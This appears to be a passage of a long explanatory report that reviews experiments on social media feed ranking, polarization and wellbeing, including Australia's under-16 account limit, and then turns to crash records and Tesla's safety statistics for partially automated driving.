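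A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects on different grounds that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for comparison. Facebook users belong to groups and follow pages that produce far more posts than they want to see, and a chronological feed can't hold back accounts that post constantly. Facebook's ranking could therefore do no more harm than a chronological feed but still do more harm than a better-designed ranking would.

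### Short sessions on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found little effect on attitudes, though they tested a much briefer treatment. They built a YouTube-like website with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, each person watched an assigned video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some people, three of the four recommendations shared the viewpoint of the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

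Letting people choose what to watch made the test more realistic. If researchers make everyone watch a partisan video, they measure its effect partly on people who would never have clicked on it.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations pull people in by becoming steadily more extreme. Some participants watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and others watched a sequence that stayed at the same level.

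Across 8,883 people, the recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect. The short sessions, which lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, are a better explanation for this than a weak treatment or an insensitive survey. The slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's own, and the survey could detect some persuasion, since the assigned first video shifted the views of moderates. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, on a small group of vulnerable people, or from the recommendations YouTube made before it changed its system in 2019.

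### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of giving a ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one.

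About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, which allowed two comparisons. Among 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, some switched the ranking on and the rest did not. Among 3,759 who started with the ranked feed, some switched the ranking off. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level.

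| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

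On one question about President Zelensky of Ukraine, 41% of people who switched the ranking on had a negative view, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

To find out what the ranking was doing, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations 58% less. (Researchers can also detect partisan skews with test accounts, as Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) did in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.)

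The ranking also changed whom people followed. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. If a user follows a conservative activist they discovered through the For You feed, they will keep seeing the activist's posts after changing to the chronological feed, which shows everyone they follow. A user who has always had the chronological feed may never have come across the activist, so switching the ranking on can introduce them to new accounts.

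The researchers tested this by checking participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Chronological feeds depend only on whom people follow. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in the feeds of people who had never had it on. No such difference existed before the experiment, and switching ranking off did not produce one.

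The same explanation could account for the null result when Guess and colleagues gave Meta's users a chronological feed. Because leaving Facebook removes even the posts of followed accounts, the explanation also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left became less polarized.

But nobody randomized whom the X users followed, so the new accounts may not have caused the change in views. Such an experiment is feasible. For *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025), researchers asked people in France and Germany to follow either news or non-news accounts for two weeks, and the news accounts had the effects the title describes.

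Users who had chosen the chronological feed were also already older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey didn't cover, such as how much they like to be in control. The results apply to the ranking X used in 2023, which it has since rewritten.

### Reranking hostile posts with a browser extension

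Gauthier and colleagues could test only the two feeds that X offered. Researchers can test their own rankings without the company's permission by using a browser extension. When a participant opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server. Software there scores and reorders them, and the browser displays the result. The control group's posts also pass through the server but keep their original order, so any delay is the same for everyone.

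The method works in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Recruitment is also expensive. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 and screened over 250,000 people to find their 9,386 participants.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment that used an extension on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. A language model flagged political posts that contained at least four of eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. These posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

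For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to the feeds of others. The researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds.

| | Participants, including controls | Change in flagged posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party (95% confidence interval) |
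|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

Hostile posts seem to affect people's feelings, because removing them and adding them had opposite effects. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. With intervals this wide, that could easily be chance, or an extra hostile post may matter more than a missing one. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

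Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the trend has lasted for decades, whereas the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the researchers could no longer detect that effect in the final survey.

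### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses the idea to decide which Community Notes to display. These are corrections that users write for other people's posts. Stray and colleagues tested a version called Diverse Approval. A language model rated each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, then did the same for an average Democrat. The lower of the two ratings was the post's bridging score.

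Suppose Democrats would rate a post mocking a Republican senator 5 and Republicans would rate it 2, while both would rate a report on flood relief 3. The mocking post has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, but its bridging score is only 2, so the flood report ranks above it. The ranker replaced political posts in the feed with ones that scored at least 3. The ranker's weak point is its language model, because the researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings against those of real Republicans and Democrats.

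Two of the other rankers applied a looser definition of "bridging", based on qualities of the writing such as compassion and reasoning. Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts that contradicted political expectations, such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

The table shows effects in standard deviations, and asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level. The measure of user experience combined questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world.

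| Ranker | Affective polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Combined, the rankers narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. Around half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although "bridging" suggests feeling warmer towards the other one. The rankers had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

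The worse user experience came mainly from "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes", which both inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow. A platform might avoid this problem by demoting insults and outrage instead, as "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did.

The rankers changed time spent by fractions of a minute a day, but people averaged only roughly 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in a desktop browser. The changes therefore amounted to a cut of about 7% on Facebook and an increase of about 11% on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it cut use by half a minute a day.

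### Dropouts, pooling and ten outcomes

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is small enough that flaws in the experiment could plausibly produce or hide it. One concern is that many participants dropped out. Of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and completed the first survey, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. The researchers had planned for as many as 12,000.

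The early departures can't have biased the comparison between rankings, because the extension didn't change anyone's feed for at least the first two weeks. Later departures could have biased it, but about 53% of people in both the treatment and control groups completed at least one follow-up survey. People in the two groups could still have left at the same rate for different reasons. The sample is a more definite problem, because people who keep a research extension for months may not be typical users.

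People had also used the new rankings for less than the experiment's six months when they answered the surveys. About 60% of the follow-up responses came from the week before the November election, when three of the rankers had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. The final survey came three to four months after the rankers started.

The researchers had planned in advance to pool the five rankers, which made a small effect easier to detect. But no platform would adopt the average of five rankings, so a company would want to know the effect of each one, and the individual results are too imprecise to show which works best. All five reduced polarization in the sample, but they shared one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization.

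The researchers also registered ten primary outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in user experience would meet that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization would not, since it was about 2.25 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. The evidence that these rankings made the platforms slightly less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

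That correction is probably too strict for the polarization result, because four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction. The researchers departed from their plan in some ways, such as merging two outcomes into the user experience measure and replacing a measure of engagement because of a software fault. Neither change affects the polarization result, but the plan did not specify exactly how to calculate the polarization index.

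### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological instead of ranked | 3 months | Not significant |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | One-third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None as large as 0.12 standard deviations |
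| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | More one-sided recommendations | 15–30 minutes | Not detectable |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | Not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 4 months before the last survey | −0.027 standard deviations |

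Both results can be right, because the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out is more than four times the one that Stray and colleagues found.

The changes also differ in how directly they target hostility. Turning off a company's ranking alters many things at once and may leave most political posts in the feed. On X, 47% of posts in the chronological feed were political, compared with 50% in the ranked feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the posts they expected to polarize people, and found a larger effect in a week than other studies found in months.

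Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. X's ranking changed policy views but not affective polarization, so a study that measured only polarization would have missed the change. The results could differ because people's feelings about the parties tend to be deep-rooted, while their views on a current event, such as a criminal investigation, may depend more on what they have read lately.

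Finally, X may differ from other platforms. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, far less than on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the fall in polarization was smaller among people who had not used X before the rankers started (0.015 standard deviations, not statistically significant). That group was also smaller, which makes the estimate less precise, so the difference could be due to chance. But both of the other experiments that found political effects took place on X, and nobody has yet tested switching people on other platforms from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

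### What individual randomization misses

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose feed ranking gives politicians more attention when they insult each other, and they start doing it on television too. People with chronological feeds would hear the insults as well. The experiment would find no difference between the groups, even if ranking had made the whole country angrier.

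The experiments also can't show how creators would adapt if everyone's feed used the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect journalists, politicians and others to become more constructive, but creators might also learn to imitate the qualities the software detects. For example, a misleading post can express compassion and include a touching personal story.

Users affect each other too. Someone who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which changes what their friends see. If some of those friends are in the control group, the measured difference between the groups will be too small.

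Researchers could capture more of these effects by randomizing whole communities. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) describes an attempt to do this on Reddit, which found no significant change in affective polarization or political trust. But its treatments were meant to change who took part in discussions, not how people felt about the other party. A platform could go further and give different rankings to different states, but this would provide only fifty units to compare, and posts would still cross state lines.

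## Experiments and surveys on feeds and wellbeing

People often confuse three questions: whether using social media affects wellbeing, whether feed ranking affects it, and whether features such as autoplay make people use an app compulsively. A teenager might feel worse because of what her friends posted, because of which posts the software put first, or because she stayed up late watching videos that played automatically. Most of the experiments address only the first question.

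### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which took place before the 2020 US election as part of the partnership between Meta and outside academics that also tested chronological feeds. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which made it less likely that only one would expect to feel better.

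After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The extra five weeks off Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and the extra weeks off Instagram by 0.041. Either effect would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy is 0.27 standard deviations. The Facebook result remained significant after a correction for the study's 61 outcomes, but the Instagram result did not.

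Among the subset of participants with phone records, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and about as long on their phones as before. The Instagram experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using TikTok, YouTube and other apps, not with using the phone less.

The effect of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the differences between age and gender groups were not quite statistically significant. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those willing to give up an app for $25 a week may be the ones who get the least from it.

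### Why smaller trials find larger effects

Seven earlier trials of quitting for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. Trials that include cutting back have found larger improvements. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch rely on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies, that covers 32 such trials. They report that it found average improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing.

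Those 32 trials had 5,544 participants, or about 170 each. With 170 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so a difference has to reach roughly 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, the pooled average will be too high. Still, 14 of the 16 trials with a clear measure of depression found a reduction, which would be very unlikely if cutting back had no effect and every trial was published.

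Expectations could also inflate the results. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) found that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% among young adults who took a week off social media. But everyone who took the break had chosen to, and there was no control group. PhillyVoice reported that Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, objected that you would see this result if you kept telling people social media was bad for them, asked them to take a break and then asked how they felt. Randomization only partly solves this, because people in a trial still know whether they have quit.

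Reviews also disagree because they pool different kinds of studies. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that some of these studies didn't reduce social media use, and that others lasted only a day or two. In a reanalysis they cite, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (by 0.175) and longer ones better (by 0.156). Early withdrawal would explain that pattern, but splitting up a dataset after seeing the overall result can also easily produce spurious patterns. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent review, which found that complete abstinence left people neither better nor worse off.

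### When only the feed changes

Deactivating an account removes the ranking along with friends' news, strangers' comments and notifications, so deactivation experiments can't show which of these mattered. The best experiments on ranking alone were mainly about politics. Piccardi and colleagues found a brief improvement in mood, and Stray and colleagues found a slightly worse user experience, but we can't learn much about depression from either result.

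Some evidence suggests that social media can do harm without any ranking. Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, and economists used the staggered dates to estimate its effect. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Facebook had no news feed at the time, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so the order of the posts did not cause this harm. Today's ranking could still make matters worse, for instance by selecting the most enviable holiday photos. The estimated effect also grew over five semesters, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026*, so trials lasting a few weeks may miss part of it.

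Users can also change their feeds themselves. UBC's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* describes a six-week trial of 393 young Canadians who had some mental health symptoms and were worried about social media. One group tried to quit, one carried on as usual, and one was trained to choose more carefully whom they followed and to avoid posts that invited comparison. Both the group that tried to quit and the trained group compared themselves with others less. But the trained group also spent less time on social media, so the trial can't separate the effect of a better feed from the effect of less use.

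### Time limits, autoplay and self-control

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Both remove a natural moment to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves, these features would raise the chance that the impulsive self moves on to the next post. The European Commission named both features, along with push notifications and personalized recommendations, in its preliminary finding against TikTok (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*).

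In time-limit trials, researchers leave those features in place and ask users to resist them. A well-known 2018 trial found that students who limited three apps to ten minutes each a day became less lonely, and those who started out depressed became less depressed. Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University tried to repeat this in four experiments with 873 young adults, using screenshots of iPhone usage records. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports that the limits did not improve wellbeing.

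Hardly anyone kept to the time limits. In the first three experiments, which mostly set a limit of 30 minutes a day, only 10% of the people who had a limit and provided later data stayed under it for even one week. For the fourth, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half the participants didn't meet it on any of the 21 days. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants in the first three experiments had been averaging nearly three hours a day, compared with about one hour in the 2018 trial. The new experiments are therefore good evidence that asking people to cut back doesn't work, but weak evidence about the effects of cutting back.

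These people hadn't asked for a limit, and they may have ignored a stranger's request to watch fewer videos simply because they liked the videos, so this doesn't prove compulsion. Money also made a big difference in the Meta experiment. On a typical day during the five extra weeks, 15–20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. But they had all agreed to the payment in advance, and quitting outright may be easier than stopping after half an hour.

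Besides habit, people can feel stuck on an app because their peers use it. In a study that Haidt and Rausch describe, American college students wanted an average of $47 to give up Instagram for a month, but would have paid to give it up if most other students on their campus did too. Staying on the app looks more like a sensible decision to avoid being left out than a failure of self-control.

A platform could easily test autoplay directly by switching it off for a random half of users and letting them switch it back on. If viewing time fell and few people turned it back on, autoplay had probably been showing them videos they didn't much want. If most people turned it back on, they probably found it convenient. The same design would work for notifications.

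### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jean Twenge blamed digital media for falling happiness among young Americans in a chapter of the 2019 *World Happiness Report*. Haidt and Rausch, writing in the 2026 edition, ask separately whether social media is safe for adolescents now and whether its spread in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in teenage depression that followed. They answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and are much more confident about the first answer.

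Part of their case concerns direct harms such as sexual extortion and cyberbullying. They say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience these harms every year, and a trial that measures average mood would largely miss them. The dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

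Odgers argues that mental health problems tend to lead young people to use these platforms more or differently, rather than result from that use. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites don't support this. They point to studies that follow the same adolescents over time, including one of 6,595 Americans, in which heavier use came before worse symptoms. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

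Neither side can settle the matter with surveys, even ones that follow the same people over time. A girl whose friends drop her might spend more time online in March and become depressed in June, without the time online causing the depression. Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual survey methods, including comparisons of the same people over time, to their own data. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

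The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski challenged the size of the link in 2019, when they analysed three large surveys and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch object that such figures combine girls with boys, social media with other screen use, and depression with general life satisfaction. A meta-analysis of 226 studies supports their point about combining outcomes. It found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Squaring the last two correlations gives about 1.7% and 3.2% of the variation, which is several times Orben and Przybylski's figure but still small. A small share of the variation is compatible with a doubled risk among the heaviest users, so the two sides are partly describing the same data with different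 measures.

*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Differences between countries are a further difficulty for the historical claim. Average life ratings among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have fallen by 0.86 points on a ten-point scale since 2006–2010, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). Over the same period, young people became happier in 85 of 136 countries, many of which use the same apps. Social media might do more damage in some cultures than in others. In English-speaking countries, girls who use it for seven or more hours a day score 0.47 standard deviations lower on life satisfaction than girls who use it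 for under an hour, a wider gap than in any other region. But researchers would still need to explain what is different about the places where it does more damage.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do under uncertainty. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge on the balance of probabilities because they think making children wait until 16 for an account does little harm, an assumption that can now be checked.

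### Australia's age limit after three months

In December 2025 Australia began requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15, taken just before the change and about three months after it. Their sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing had not changed. About 65% said the law had not affected them, 20% reported a negative impact and 12% a positive one. Some complained that it was harder to keep in touch with people.

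The survey is a poor test of whether leaving social media helps, because most children who had accounts kept them. The share with an account fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%, and half of those who still had one said the platform hadn't asked their age. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would rise by only 0.02, because about one child in ten lost an account. That is far too small a change for a survey of 803 to detect. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that a separate study of 408 adolescents found more than 85% of under-16s still using restricted platforms, some through other people's accounts or fake ones.

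### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse. It could also mean that 6% of users feel worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else is affected, or that a slightly larger group is badly hurt while everyone else gains a little. These cases would need very different policies, but readers can't distinguish between them if a trial reports only averages.

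Even a small rise in everyone's wellbeing can considerably reduce the share of people with very low scores. Haidt and Rausch start from a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations cuts that share to 5.0%, a fall of about a third. But the result depends heavily on the size of the increase. With the 0.06 from the Facebook experiment, the share falls only to 6.8%, or by about a ninth.

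Some evidence hints at a vulnerable minority. In a trial of 220 distressed young people, those asked to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the control group. Allcott and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between people who were happier at the start and those who were unhappier. But they split their sample at the median, and a badly affected 6% would be hard to detect within half the sample.

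To find such a minority, researchers could name the likely groups in advance and recruit enough people from each, since 6% of an ordinary 220-person trial is only 13 people. They could also have each person switch several times, in random order, between weeks on and weeks off an app. Someone whose mood drops every time she goes back is probably reacting to the app, even if the average participant isn't. Randomizing whole schools would show what happens when a child's friends leave the app too.

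Trials need far more participants to detect effects on the most serious outcomes. If 1% of teenagers needed hospital treatment for self-harm each year and social media raised that to 1.2%, a trial would need about 43,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a platform or a government is likely to be able to run a trial that large. Australia's evaluation will use surveys, administrative records and phone-tracking data until late 2027, but the law took effect nationwide on the same day, so no Australian under-16s can serve as a control group.

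## Crash records and insurance claims

The field trials with volunteers covered too few miles to show whether partial automation causes or prevents crashes, but records of ordinary driving cover billions of miles. Each source of these records counts something different. NHTSA collects crash reports from carmakers, Tesla publishes its own crash rates, and IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), study police reports and insurance claims.

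| Source | What it counts | What it divides the count by | Does it show whether the automation was on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Serious crashes within 30 seconds of use | Nothing | Yes, if the carmaker knows |
| Tesla's safety report | Crashes that set off airbags within five seconds of use | Miles driven | Yes |
| IIHS's study of police reports | Crashes of cars that have the feature | Miles, estimated from odometer readings | No |
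| HLDI's studies | Insurance claims for cars that have the feature | Years of insurance cover | No |

### What carmakers must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it now applies to 106 companies, including operators of driverless cars, and about 43 of them are likely to report crashes with partial automation in a given year. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a carmaker must report such a crash if:

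- it happened on a public road in the United States;
- partial automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, or the driver tried to turn it on in that time; and
- somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off in any of the vehicles, or one of them hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

Manufacturers must report a crash regardless of who was at fault. For example, if another driver runs a red light and hits a Ford that is using BlueCruise, and an airbag goes off in either vehicle, Ford has to report it. Ford must file within five days of learning about the crash, whether from the car's own data, a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts.

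NHTSA keeps the 30-second window because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the automation is on. A car at 70 mph covers about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so the reports probably include some crashes that the automation played no part in. That suits a regulator looking for defects, because it can only examine crashes it knows about and can discard irrelevant reports.

NHTSA loosened the order starting in June 2025. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal it that year, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes, and usually only one company has to report each crash. If a car is towed but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag goes off, companies normally have to report the crash only if it involved a driverless system.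 In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years without changing the requirements. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Counts without miles

NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports a year on partial automation. Nobody can calculate crash rates from them because the order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have sold or how far people have driven them. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

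Carmakers also differ in how many of their own crashes they hear about, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 95 because its cars transmit crash data, while the other relies on owners to report crashes and learns of 30. The first company would appear to have about three times as many crashes.

This makes Tesla's share of the reports hard to interpret. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) puts that share at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert, who is often critical of Tesla, accepts that its drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. Tesla's cars also transmit a lot of data.

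The trend is hard to interpret too. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla reported a record 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's blog post, counts 950 Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Crashes grew faster than the number of paying FSD users, which rose by 67% in the year to September. But each user may have driven more miles with FSD on, and the crash count seems to include Autopilot as well.

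### Tesla's own crash rates

Tesla publishes mileage as well as collision counts. In February 2026 it reported 830 "major collisions" in roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla's figure for the average US vehicle was one every 660,000 miles, which makes FSD look eight times safer. By November Tesla claimed that FSD had nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead.

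Tesla classes a collision involving one of its own cars as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It counts the collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision. Tesla calculates the US average from the miles that all American vehicles drive and the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one car needed towing. The government doesn't split those crashes into highway and other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla uses the split from its own manually driven cars.

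Tesla considers a comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct test. *Article 39*, Tesla's submission to European regulators, contains the fullest version and covers North America from January to October 2025. The Dutch vehicle authority spent several months auditing the data with Tesla. The comparison group below had active safety features such as emergency braking.

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Airbag crashes with FSD | Per 100 million miles with FSD | Per 100 million miles driven manually | Difference |
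|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 11.8 | 21.3 | −45% |
| Main roads | 201 | 29 | 14.4 | 45.9 | −69% |
| Town streets | 423 | 162 | 38.3 | 76.0 | −50% |
| Local access roads | 82 | 49 | 59.7 | 99.9 | −40% |

Adding up the rows gives FSD 61% fewer crashes per mile. This overstates FSD's advantage because 63% of its miles were on highways, where crashes per mile are lowest, compared with 46% of manual miles. If manual drivers had covered FSD's miles on each type of road at their usual crash rates, they would have had about 753 airbag crashes. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer. This method makes the car about twice as safe, while another method using the same company's data makes it eight or nine times safer.

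Even the twofold difference may not be due to FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was, and that the results are "not … causal estimates". If drivers take over in heavy rain, crashes that follow count as manual-driving crashes. The FSD group also includes only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, and Tesla doesn't describe a similar limit for the manual group. The figures measure FSD with a person ready to intervene, so they don't show how safely the software would drive alone.

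The mix of roads also affects trends. Motorhead notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, and says that miles per collision have fallen. At the rates in the table, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before on each type of road.

*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) also describes early results from Tesla's European customers. Up to late August 2026, FSD had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,296 million. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre. Adjusting for the mix of highways and other roads reduces the figure to about 3.4, and with only 12 FSD collisions, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to more than six.

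### The objections of 2026

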